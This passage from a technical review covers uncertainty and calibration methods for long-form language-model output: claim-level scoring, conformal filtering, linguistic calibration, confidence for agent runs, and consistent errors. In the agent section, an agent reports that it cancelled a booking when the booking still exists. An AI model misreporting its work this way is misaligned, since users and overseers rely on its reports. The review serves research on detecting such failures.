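2. GPT-3.5 finds the passage that expresses each claim. Because it may reword the passage, a program looks for the sentence in the paragraph that best matches it.
3. The geometric mean of the passage's token probabilities is the claim's confidence.
4. GPT-4 judges whether retrieved Wikipedia passages support the claim, which provides the correctness label.

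The score lies between 0 and 1, so Liu and colleagues can compare it with the share of correct claims. Testing calibration claim by claim is sometimes called atomic calibration. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on biographies, on descriptions of other Wikipedia topics, and on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several short answers.

| Task | Calibration error, original | Calibration error with LitCab | Brier score with LitCab |
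|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.267 |
| Other Wikipedia topics | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.171 |
| QAMPARI | 0.290 | 0.096 | 0.142 |

LitCab helped greatly on QAMPARI but barely changed the results on biographies, where the Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that results from giving every claim 50% confidence.

Step 2 can also give a true claim and a false one the same confidence, if both come from the same sentence and the program scores the whole sentence. Scoring only the exact words of each claim avoids this, but each token's probability still depends on the text before it. After wrongly writing that someone is an architect, a model may assign a high probability to "designed", which it would not have done without the earlier mistake.

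### When the samples share a false premise

Agreement between full texts can hide the same kind of error. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) shows this with biographies that Llama 3.3 70B generated for Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing car designer. One biography described him as an Irish architect and included an invented firm, building and awards. All 11 of its claims were false. Three of the five sampled texts described him as an architect, so that claim had a support of 0.6. But in three answers to a separate question about his profession, the model gave "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

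Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ), combines support with these separate answers:

1. Sample five long texts at temperature 1 and extract their claims.
2. Measure each claim's support, the share of the five texts that entail it.
3. Write up to three questions about each claim and have the model answer each one three times, in a session that doesn't contain the long text.
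4. Ask the model to estimate, as a percentage, how much these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The claim's faithfulness, F, is 1 minus the average contradiction.
5. Pass some of each claim's unfaithfulness on to later claims, and combine the result with support.

In step 5, the weight for claim i is

W(cᵢ) = Σ [1 − F(cⱼ)] × e^(−λ(i − j)), over all claims j up to and including i

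The exponential makes an early error matter less as the text moves away from it, at a rate set by λ. For Byrne's profession, the contradiction estimates were 50%, 100% and 100%, which gives a faithfulness of 0.17. The 50% is odd, because it compares "He is an architect" with the claim that he is an Irish architect. The percentages are only rough judgements by the same model that wrote the text.

The final formula also contradicts the paper's discussion of the Byrne example. Fan and colleagues define uncertainty as support multiplied by W, which gives zero uncertainty to a claim that no sample supports. In the Byrne example, they treat low support as a sign of doubt and describe low faithfulness as reducing the value of support. Anyone implementing the method from the paper would have to resolve this inconsistency.

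IUQ was tested on biographies of 50 people and descriptions of 50 topics from LongFact, a set of prompts about subjects such as science and history. For GPT-4o alone, this produced 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers. GPT-4o also labelled the claims, using Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average AUROC over six models, but the average for token probability leaves out GPT-4o, where it wasn't available.

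| Claim score | Biographies | LongFact topics |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 0.620 | 0.552 |
| Support | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Support provides most of the improvement over token probability, and IUQ adds a further 0.031 and 0.018. For GPT-4o, IUQ did no better than closeness on biographies. All the sample-based scores did worse on LongFact, so results for biographies may not transfer to other factual writing.

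Fan and colleagues also tested whether the earlier claims in the text matter, using a variant of IUQ that compares the separate answers with later claims instead. If IUQ's gain came entirely from detecting claims invented to fit earlier text, this variant should not have improved on support. It still produced more than 40% of IUQ's average gain on both datasets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding a further consistency check, whichever part of the text it uses. Passing unfaithfulness on to later claims added little, raising the average AUROC over four models by about 0.006 on biographies and 0.005 on LongFact.

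IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method, according to Fan and colleagues. Their baseline includes the tokens used to label the claims with Wikipedia, a step an operator would not need in normal use. Without labelling, the increase is about 81%, and scoring five texts that take about 1,300 tokens to write takes roughly 250,000 tokens.

### From separate claims to the whole answer

Many users want to know how far they can trust the whole text, which requires combining the scores. If a text has ten claims and each has a 0.9 probability of being right, the average confidence is 0.9. But if the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are right is

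0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The average of the claim confidences is the expected share of correct claims, and their product is the probability that the text has no errors. SelfCheckGPT and LUQ average over sentences. Averaging suits a label such as the share of supported facts, but a lawyer checking a contract summary may need every claim to be right.

Dependence between claims doesn't affect the expected share, which is 0.9 whether or not errors occur together. It can greatly change the probability that the whole text is right:

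| How the ten claims depend on each other | Expected share correct | Probability that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is wrong every time | 0.9 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| All right or all wrong together | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without information about how the claims depend on each other, their confidences give only bounds on the probability that all of them are right. That probability is at most the lowest confidence and at least 1 minus the sum of the individual error probabilities. For ten claims at 0.9, the bounds are 0 and 0.9, which is almost no help. For ten claims at 0.99, they are 0.90 and 0.99.

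Errors in real text occur together. In Manakul and colleagues' data, 40% of all sentences were entirely inaccurate, and passages had eight sentences on average. If such errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, we would expect fewer than one of the 238 passages to consist only of entirely inaccurate sentences, but 32 did. Some people are harder for the model to write about accurately than others, and one wrong premise can also make everything after it wrong.

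The chain rule accounts for the effect of a premise by multiplying the probabilities that each claim is right given that the earlier ones are. Suppose a biography has a 0.9 probability of getting the person's profession right. If it does, each of nine further claims has an independent 0.95 probability of being right, but if it doesn't, they are all wrong. The probability that all ten claims are right is 0.9 × 0.95⁹, or 0.57. Taken separately, each later claim has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Multiplying all ten probabilities as if the claims were independent would give 0.22, because it counts the risk of a wrong profession ten times.

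None of the claim scores discussed here directly gives the probabilities this calculation needs. Token probabilities depend on the earlier text, but not on whether that text is true. Scores based on support or on separate questions treat each claim on its own. An operator who needs a probability for the whole text therefore has to model the dependence between claims or calibrate a score against labels for whole texts.

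### How the choice of claims changes the score

Even the average depends on how the answer is split into claims. "She was born in Lyon in 1921" can be one claim or two. If the place and the year each have an independent 0.9 probability of being right, the two smaller claims have a confidence of 0.9 each, but the combined claim has 0.81. With four such facts in one claim, the confidence falls to 0.66. All of these confidences can be perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't use the same threshold for claims of different sizes.

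The score also depends on how partly correct units are counted. In the GPT-3 passages, 27% of sentences were accurate, but giving partly inaccurate sentences half credit raises the average to 44%. Manakul and colleagues give these sentences no credit when testing individual sentences, and half credit when rating whole passages.

Extraction prompts also produce claims of very different sizes, so a "claim" isn't a fixed unit. Farquhar and colleagues' biographies had one claim for every 62 characters, or about ten words, while *FActScore* extracted about one fact for every five words of Zhang and colleagues' biographies. The texts came from different models and prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison.

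Zhang and colleagues did compare units directly. One variant of LUQ has ChatGPT break each text into small facts before checking support. This improved the correlation for all six models, by 0.02 to 0.06:

| Model | Sentences | Small facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Yi 34B | −0.74 | −0.80 |
| Tulu 2 70B | −0.78 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.85 | −0.87 |
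| Vicuna 33B | −0.72 | −0.76 |

Smaller units may help because the classifier no longer has to give one verdict on a partly supported sentence. But *FActScore* also used ChatGPT to split the texts when it produced the correctness labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may give the variant an unfair advantage, since the scores and labels are then based on similar splits of the text. A test with a different extractor for the labels would help separate the two explanations.

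Trivial claims can raise average accuracy without making a text more useful. If three of six substantive claims are right, accuracy is 50%. Adding four safe statements, such as "She was a scientist" and "She had a career", raises it to 70%. Such claims can also raise the AUROC, because they are easy to rank above doubtful dates and names. Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because safe statements can all be different. Claims could be weighted by importance, but someone would have to decide what is important to the user.

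Vague claims have a similar advantage when the score is based on support. In the false biography of Byrne, the claims that he strongly advocated sustainability and that he influenced architecture globally each had a support of 0.6. The claims naming a firm, a building and awards each had 0.2. All of these claims were false, but other invented biographies could more easily match the vague ones.

### What splitting can lose

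A claim can lose or change its meaning when it is extracted from the text. "He won it again in 1998" is incomplete without the names of the person and the prize. "Early reports said that he had resigned" can become "He resigned", which changes an accurate statement about the reports into a possibly false one about the person. Fan and colleagues ask the extracting model for self-contained facts, which helps with missing names, but the model may still drop qualifications.

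Restoring the context conflicts with the need for independent evidence. Farquhar and colleagues include the earlier text with their questions to identify the person and event each one is about, but that text can also lead the model to repeat an earlier mistake. IUQ avoids this by leaving out the long text, but its questions must then contain enough detail on their own. One question was what award Byrne had received. Answers naming different awards need not conflict, because a person can receive several, and the false claim about an award got a fairly high faithfulness score of 0.72.

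Scoring only the claims in an answer doesn't account for omissions. For the earlier question about lupus, an answer that mentions only the skin and kidneys would get full marks because both claims are correct, although the reference answer also includes the brain and heart. The graph method could partly fix this because it collects claims from every sample. A claim that is missing from the chosen answer but strongly supported by the other samples may be an important omission. The method can't find facts that appear in none of the samples, and a rule that deletes doubtful claims may create more omissions.

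In an argument, correctness also depends on how the claims relate to each other. "The hospital changed its disinfectant in March" and "Infections fell in April" may both be true, but it may not follow that the change caused the fall. An extractor that lists only those two claims misses the mistake. Similarly, every line of a mathematical proof can be true even if the proof is invalid. The claims in a short story usually have no facts to match, and the story's quality depends on things like plot and style.

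The evidence for claim-level scores comes mainly from texts that resemble encyclopaedia entries, which are among the easiest to divide into separate facts. Zhang and colleagues chose biographies, and later diseases, because they wanted clear questions with definite answers. They rejected a set of broad explanatory questions, such as how different animals perceive colours, because they have many good answers.

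## One confidence statement for a whole long answer

Suppose a system marks a biography containing ten claims "70% confident". The figure could mean a 70% chance that all ten claims are right, or certainty that exactly seven are right and three are wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, describe this ambiguity and remove it by replacing the single number with a distribution.

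### A distribution over degrees of correctness

Their statement has the form "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct", with a separate x for each possible y. In practice, y is a grade from 0 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. One answer might have a 70% chance of deserving 1 and a 30% chance of deserving 0, while another might be equally likely to deserve 0.6 or 0.8. Both have an expected grade of 0.7, but only the first has any chance of being completely correct.

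Huang and colleagues obtain the distribution in two ways:

- **Repeated self-evaluation.** The model grades its own answer several times without seeing a reference answer. The share of evaluations that give each grade becomes the probability of that grade.
- **Pairwise consistency.** A program compares the answer with other sampled answers and records how similar each pair is. If six of ten comparisons give 0.8 and four give 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 that the answer is 80% correct and 0.4 that it is 40% correct.

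Pairwise consistency keeps the spread of the similarities instead of averaging them, as minimum Bayes risk does. Depending on the task, pairwise consistency compares whole texts, their sentences, their claims or the names they mention.

To test such a distribution, Huang and colleagues compute a calibration error for each grade separately and then average the errors, weighting each by how common the grade is:

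ECE-M = Σ P(Y = s) × ECE(s), over all grades s

Here Y is the grade that an answer actually receives, and ECE(s) is the ordinary calibration error of the stated probabilities for grade s. In an invented example with three grades, a method states the same distribution for every answer:

| Grade | Stated probability | Share of answers with this grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
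| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ECE-M is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.14. If the method had output 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the error would have been 0, even though the output would still be the same for every answer. The measure also ignores the distance between grades. If every answer deserves full marks, a method that puts all its confidence on a grade of 0.8 and one that puts it all on 0 both have an ECE-M of 1. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between the expected grade and the actual grade.

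Their tests used five models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. ASQA has factual questions that need a long answer, QAMPARI asks for lists, ELI5 asks for open-ended explanations, and CNN/DailyMail asks for summaries of news articles. GPT-4 graded the answers, except on QAMPARI, where a program compared the lists with the references. Each cell gives the ECE-M, followed by the correlation, averaged over the models.

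| Source of the confidence | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.28; 0.01 | 0.27; 0.11 | 0.30; −0.12 | 0.77; −0.08 |
| Repeated true-or-false rating | 0.33; 0.14 | 0.25; 0.17 | 0.30; 0.12 | 0.79; 0.11 |
| Repeated self-evaluation | 0.29; 0.16 | 0.43; 0.22 | 0.31; 0.27 | 0.15; 0.19 |
| Pairwise consistency | 0.18; 0.47 | 0.26; 0.39 | 0.25; 0.25 | 0.65; 0.16 |

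Pairwise consistency had the highest correlation on the two factual sets, where it is clearer what counts as agreement. On explanations and summaries, self-evaluation had a slightly higher correlation, though neither method ranked the answers well.

The first row shows how misleading ECE-M can be. The string probability of a long text is close to 0, so this method put nearly all its confidence on the lowest grade for every answer. If no answer gets a 0, its ECE-M is the sum of the squared shares of the other grades. That sum is small when grades vary and large when most answers get the same grade. The difference between 0.28 on ASQA and 0.77 on summaries therefore probably reflects the spread of GPT-4's grades, not the quality of the confidence.

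Keeping the whole distribution helps. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of the consistency method, one that averaged the word-overlap similarities into a single number and one that kept them separate. The correlation was identical because both versions have the same mean, but keeping the similarities separate lowered the ECE-M on all four datasets. On ASQA, for example, it fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

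Stronger models were not always better calibrated. On ASQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average grade (0.73) and the highest ECE-M (0.27), while Llama 3 8B had a grade of 0.55 and an ECE-M of 0.14.

An operator can use the distribution to calculate the probability that a grade will reach a chosen level. Huang and colleagues had Llama 2 13B answer when this probability was high enough and sent the other questions to GPT-4. Routing questions this way with pairwise consistency generally produced more good answers for the same spending than the other confidence methods did. The averaged version did about as well as choosing at random which questions to send to GPT-4.

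### Sets that contain an acceptable answer

Conformal prediction works in the other direction. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate first, and the method uses graded examples to decide how much the system has to hedge its output to meet that rate. For a classifier, hedging means returning several labels instead of one. Nobody can check every possible text in this way, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling:

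1. Sample an answer.
2. Discard it if its length-normalised score is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Stop when a score for the whole set, such as the sum of its members' scores, is high enough, or after 20 samples. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The three cut-offs control how often the set contains at least one acceptable answer. Suppose, unrealistically, that each sample is acceptable with a known probability of 0.4, independently of the others. Five samples would all be unacceptable with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so five would be enough for an error rate of 10%. Real success rates are unknown and differ between questions, so the method needs calibration.

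During calibration, a program tries many combinations of cut-offs on graded prompts and counts how often each one produces a set with no acceptable answer. It then tests whether the true failure rate could still be above the target. With 100 prompts, a target of 20% and a 5% risk of approving a bad setting, a single combination is approved only if it fails on 13 prompts or fewer. The limit is not 14 because a combination with a true failure rate of 20% would fail on 14 or fewer prompts more than 5% of the time. Testing many combinations requires a further correction. From the approved combinations, the program picks one that keeps the sets small and wastes few samples. If none are approved, the method abstains.

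The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. With a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration prompts, at least 80% of new prompts will receive a set with an acceptable answer. The guarantee assumes that the calibration and new prompts are independent draws from the same source, so it no longer applies if users start asking different kinds of question.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate stayed at or below the target in all three tasks. On trivia, using the answers' scores to decide when to stop sampling produced sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those produced by taking a fixed number of samples.

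The guarantee's usefulness depends on the definition of "acceptable". An X-ray report passed if a classifier assigned it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. A summary passed if its word overlap with a human summary reached 0.35, so one with a wrong date could easily pass. The user also doesn't learn which answer in the set is acceptable. A radiologist can check three draft reports against the image, but someone who asked a factual question because they didn't know the answer has no similar way to check.

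Quach and colleagues partly address this by also selecting individual sentences from the sampled answers. They use a second calibration to set a cut-off so that, in a chosen fraction of cases, every selected sentence is correct.

### Removing claims until the rest is right

The central idea of *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) is to select the reliable parts of an answer. The method returns one text instead of a set of texts. A vaguer text is compatible with more possible truths. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is right for any birthplace in that state, but "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm" is right for only one. Making a text less specific therefore has the same effect as adding answers to a set.

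The method makes an answer less specific by deleting claims. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, and the method scores each one, for example by counting how many of five other sampled answers contain it. The method then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new answer.

To choose the threshold, people label the claims in n calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the program finds the highest score among its false claims, because the threshold must exceed that score to make the text fully correct. It then sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

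Suppose nine answers give the values 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.63 and 0.90, and the target is for 80% of texts to be correct. The threshold is the eighth value, because 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the program deletes all claims with scores of 0.63 or lower. A new answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the first eight, and if it is, the threshold removes all its false claims.

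This argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new prompt with any calibration prompt wouldn't change the probabilities. The scores don't have to be accurate. Even random scores would meet the target, but the program would have to delete many more true claims. In the extreme, it deletes everything, and the empty text counts as correct because it asserts nothing. The method's success should therefore be judged by how much content is lost.

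Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three sources and labelled the claims by hand. These are approximate results when the score is the count over other samples:

| Task | Texts fully correct before | Texts fully correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from web searches | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

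The labels counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors.

The method met its target on average over 1,000 random splits of the answers into calibration and test halves, but the share of correct texts had a standard deviation of about 0.09 between splits. Part of this variation comes from testing on only 25 texts, but an operator who calibrates once on so few examples could still fall well below the target. Quach and colleagues' second probability covers this risk, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. Small calibration sets also limit how strict the target can be. With 50 examples, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee without deleting everything is about 2%.

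The guarantee is also an average over prompts. If 80% of requests concern well-known people and 98% of the texts about them are correct, the system can meet an overall target of 90% even if only 58% of the texts about obscure people are correct. A user who asks about an obscure person can't take 90% as the probability that the text is correct.

Deletion can also leave a text that is true but no longer useful. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name, and the filtered text described only the blues musician. When asked for the sum i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, GPT-4 gave the wrong value for the middle term and hence for the sum. The filter removed both errors and kept the correct values of two powers of i, which don't answer the question. Mohri and Hashimoto's method assumes that a text is factual exactly when each of its claims is. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent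 Factuality* (2025) also requires the remaining claims to be coherent, which matters for reasoning because later steps depend on earlier ones.

The operator can also relax the requirement that every remaining claim be right and require, say, that at least 90% of the claims be right in at least 80% of texts. This variant uses two percentages, similar to those of Huang and colleagues. Mohri and Hashimoto found that the looser requirement preserved little additional content.

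### Calibration judged through the reader

A text can also keep its doubtful claims and express how doubtful they are. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, give the example of a clinical note that lists a 60% chance of Condition A, with B and C as other possibilities. A doctor can act on that note but would have nothing to act on if the diagnosis were deleted.

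Such a note has no single probability to compare with a single verdict, so Band and colleagues test the reader's forecasts. A person reads the text z and then makes a forecast f(x, z), which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question x. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts are calibrated. In the version they measure, calibration means that when readers give their top answer a probability of 0.6, that answer is right 60% of the time.

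This definition reduces calibrating prose to calibrating a classifier, so no one has to split the text into claims or grade it as a whole. It also makes calibration depend on the reader and the questions. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%, the same text can be calibrated for the first reader but not the second.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

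1. **Learning to express doubt.** The base model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A larger model merges them into one paragraph that states how confident it is in each claim, based on how often the claim appeared. Llama then learns to write such paragraphs directly.
2. **Learning to be calibrated.** Llama writes a paragraph about the topic of a trivia question. A simulated reader, built from two small models, extracts the possible answers from the paragraph and assigns each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts Llama to increase it.

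The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so exaggeration lowers the average reward. Suppose Condition A is the right diagnosis in 60% of similar cases and Condition B in the other 40%. Text that leads the reader to a 60–40 forecast gets an average reward of −0.67. Text that leads to 90–10 gets −0.98, because the reward is so low when B is right.

Band and colleagues mainly compared the calibrated model with a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained on the same trivia data to give correct answers. The calibrated model led to much lower calibration error in readers' forecasts, with accuracy at least as high. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions not used in training. The calibrated model's calibration error was comparable to that of GPT-4, which was far more accurate.

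Readers in the experiments were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. This isolates the effect of the text. But a real doctor would combine the note with other knowledge, and the resulting forecasts might not be calibrated. The training also requires access to the model's weights.

The method also transferred to 500 biographies, where Band and colleagues checked calibration claim by claim. The model from the first stage alone was more accurate there than the one trained for correct answers, which they attribute to the first-stage model's less precise claims. One biography, of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, gave "75% confidence" that he had been a chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren". A reader can't tell whether the figure applies to both teams or to at least one, so even a single sentence can have the same ambiguity as a whole text.

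### Whether words track confidence

Many of the trained model's statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Ordinary models more often write "probably" or "I think". Two 2026 studies examined what we can learn from such words.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with how people understand these phrases. They combined earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings each. "Impossible" has the value 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 to express doubt in words, and used the table to convert the words into scores.

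The scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on science questions, they beat semantic entropy by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school maths, where the scores did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues attribute such failures to models and people meaning different things by the same words. For example, models often use "possible" when they are considerably more certain than a person using that word would be.

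Their method, VOCAL, learns a separate table of phrase values for each model. It chooses the values to minimise the log loss on graded answers, and pulls phrases with similar meanings towards similar values so that rare ones don't depend on only a few examples. They report that it clearly outperforms other scores based on one sample and performs about as well as methods that need several. But the table only helps software that looks up the phrases, because a person who reads "possible" in the model's answer will still understand it in the usual way.

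A table for each model also works best if the model uses its words consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this consistency on 13 models and 11 datasets, without assuming that the words have their human meanings. They estimated the model's confidence in each sentence as the share of other sampled answers that don't contradict it. They then gave each phrase, such as "I think", the average confidence of the sentences that contain it.

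Liu and Cohan applied these values to new questions from the same dataset, where the values differed from the measured confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On other datasets, the average difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest difference in both cases, but its phrases all had similar values, which makes a small difference easier to achieve.

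Most models seemed to keep their phrases in much the same order across datasets. For Qwen3 32B, the average rank correlation was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when the absence of any hedge was not counted as one of the phrases. Hedged sentences were thus fairly consistently less certain than unhedged ones, but the order of the hedges themselves varied much more between datasets. This suggests that a VOCAL table fitted to one kind of question may need refitting for another, though Liu and Cohan measured agreement between samples, whereas VOCAL fits correctness.

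### The run of an agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several turns, calling tools and exchanging messages with a user. It may report in its closing message that it has cancelled a booking when the booking is still there. So the natural unit for the confidence statement is the whole run, or trajectory, and the correctness label is whether the task succeeded.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how well existing scores transfer to this unit. They ran five models, including GPT-4o mini and MiniMax-M3, on 478 tasks from four sets. One set tests general tool use, and the others simulate customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. For each task, they did one main run at temperature 0, which either succeeded or failed, and three more runs at temperature 0.7 to measure agreement.

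| Score for the run | Extra work per task | Average of the best AUROC in each combination |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.628 |
| Model's rating of its own run | One call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between closing messages | Three runs | 0.603 |
| Agreement between types of action | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to a judging model | Three runs and three calls | 0.686 |

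The last column shows the best variant for each model and task set, chosen after the results were known, which favours scores with many variants. Token probabilities had the most variants and still did poorly. Agreement on the outcome had only one variant, so its 0.686 was not selected in this way.

Getting one confidence score from token probabilities requires a rule for combining turns, and no rule worked everywhere. For Qwen3.5 9B on telecoms tasks, averaging the string probabilities of all the actions gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first action gave 0.23. An operator who chose the second rule without testing it would usually have trusted failed runs more than successful ones.

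Agreement also needs a new definition, because two runs can take different routes to the same result. One version compares the types of action each run used. If one run searches, cancels and sends a message, and another searches and sends a message, they share two of three types, so their agreement is 0.67. This ignores details such as which booking the agent cancelled. The judging model instead compares both runs and labels whether they reached the same outcome. On pairs that Bouchard and Chauhan could check against the final state of the database, 88% of its "same" labels were correct, and it found 93% of the true matches.

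Comparing whole runs seems to capture more than uncertainty about the next step. Resampling only GPT-4o mini's next action in a fixed airline conversation gave an AUROC of at most 0.59. But the simulated customer also gives new responses in each full run, so disagreement between runs reflects both participants.

Models' ratings of their own runs were the best inexpensive option, but they were not reliable as probabilities. Their calibration error ranged from 0.05, for GPT-4o mini on telecoms tasks, to 0.56. Many comparisons between scores are uncertain because the task sets are small, with only 50 tasks in the airline set.

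All these scores require a completed run, so they can trigger a review but can't stop the agent from taking a wrong action during the run. Agreement is even harder to use in live service, where repeating a run could mean making the same payment four times. Agreement suits tasks that an operator can run first on a copy of the system.

### What 80% means under each definition

A figure of 80% supports a different conclusion under each definition, assuming that the calibration holds:

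| Definition | What the user can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over grades, with 80% on full marks | This answer has an 80% chance of being completely correct | How bad it is otherwise, unless the user sees the rest of the distribution |
| Conformal answer set | For 80% of similar questions, at least one answer in the set is acceptable | Which answer it is |
| Conformal claim removal | 80% of similar texts contain no false claims after filtering | Which true claims the filter removed, and whether this text is harder than average |
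| Linguistic calibration | When readers give their top answer 80%, it is right 80% of the time | Whether this holds for other readers or other kinds of question |
| Confidence in an agent's run | The completed run has an 80% chance of having achieved the task | Which step went wrong if it failed |

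## When agreement between answers is not a sign of correctness

Most of the scores described so far depend on how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. They are unreliable when the model repeats the same mistake. They can also fail when the model varies its answers because the question is unclear or has several right answers.

### Confabulations and consistent errors

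Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) in some samples and the wrong one (KRAS G12D) in others. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, which sampling again doesn't expose.

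Their evidence that confabulations are a major source of error is indirect. A classifier trained on the model's internal state can in principle learn to detect any kind of error, but it ranked answers less accurately than semantic entropy did. However, the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset, so it may have been too weak to use this advantage.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's greedy answer with 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

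That share depends on the number of samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, five samples will all give that answer in 77% of runs, but 15 samples will all give it in only 46%.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error. These are average AUROCs over four models with 7 to 12 or 14 billion parameters and both question sets:

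| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Self-consistent errors have semantic entropy close to 0 by definition, so semantic entropy could not detect them. The other scores were not limited in this way, but they also did worse on these errors. The probes in the table were trained on one question set and tested on the other.

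The method in the last row runs the first model's answer through a second model and trains another probe on the second model's hidden states. This helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The method needs graded answers for training and access to the second model's hidden states.

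A score can have a high overall AUROC and still fail to detect one kind of error, because the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the values for each kind, weighted by how common it is. If a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88, or 0.80, despite doing no better than chance on that fifth. This is close to the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different models, so a fifth isn't an estimate of the true share.

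In Wang and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, the most common answer from Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, made up 83.5% of the samples on average and was right 48.2% of the time. Even if all the samples agreed whenever that answer was right, it must have made up an average of at least (0.835 − 0.482) / 0.518, or about 68%, of the samples when it was wrong. So for more than a third of the questions the model got wrong, at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so this proportion may differ on other questions.

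### The clustering critique

Consistent errors are central to a broader critique by Tiejin Chen, Longchao Da and colleagues, *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026). They argue that the main uncertainty methods are forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups by similarity without any examples of the right grouping. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, and the eigenvalue score of Lin and colleagues relies on the mathematics of a standard clustering method. They interpret P(True) as testing whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal space associated with true statements.

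None of these methods uses any information from outside the model, so according to the critique they measure internal consistency, not factual correctness. The critique does not cover token entropy, comparisons between separately trained models, or classifiers trained on graded answers.

The description fits the first two methods well, but the evidence on P(True) is weaker. That evidence is a plot in which the hidden states of answers with high and low P(True) form separate groups. The model computes the probability of "True" from its hidden states, so we should expect some separation. The plot doesn't show whether the groups correspond to right and wrong answers.

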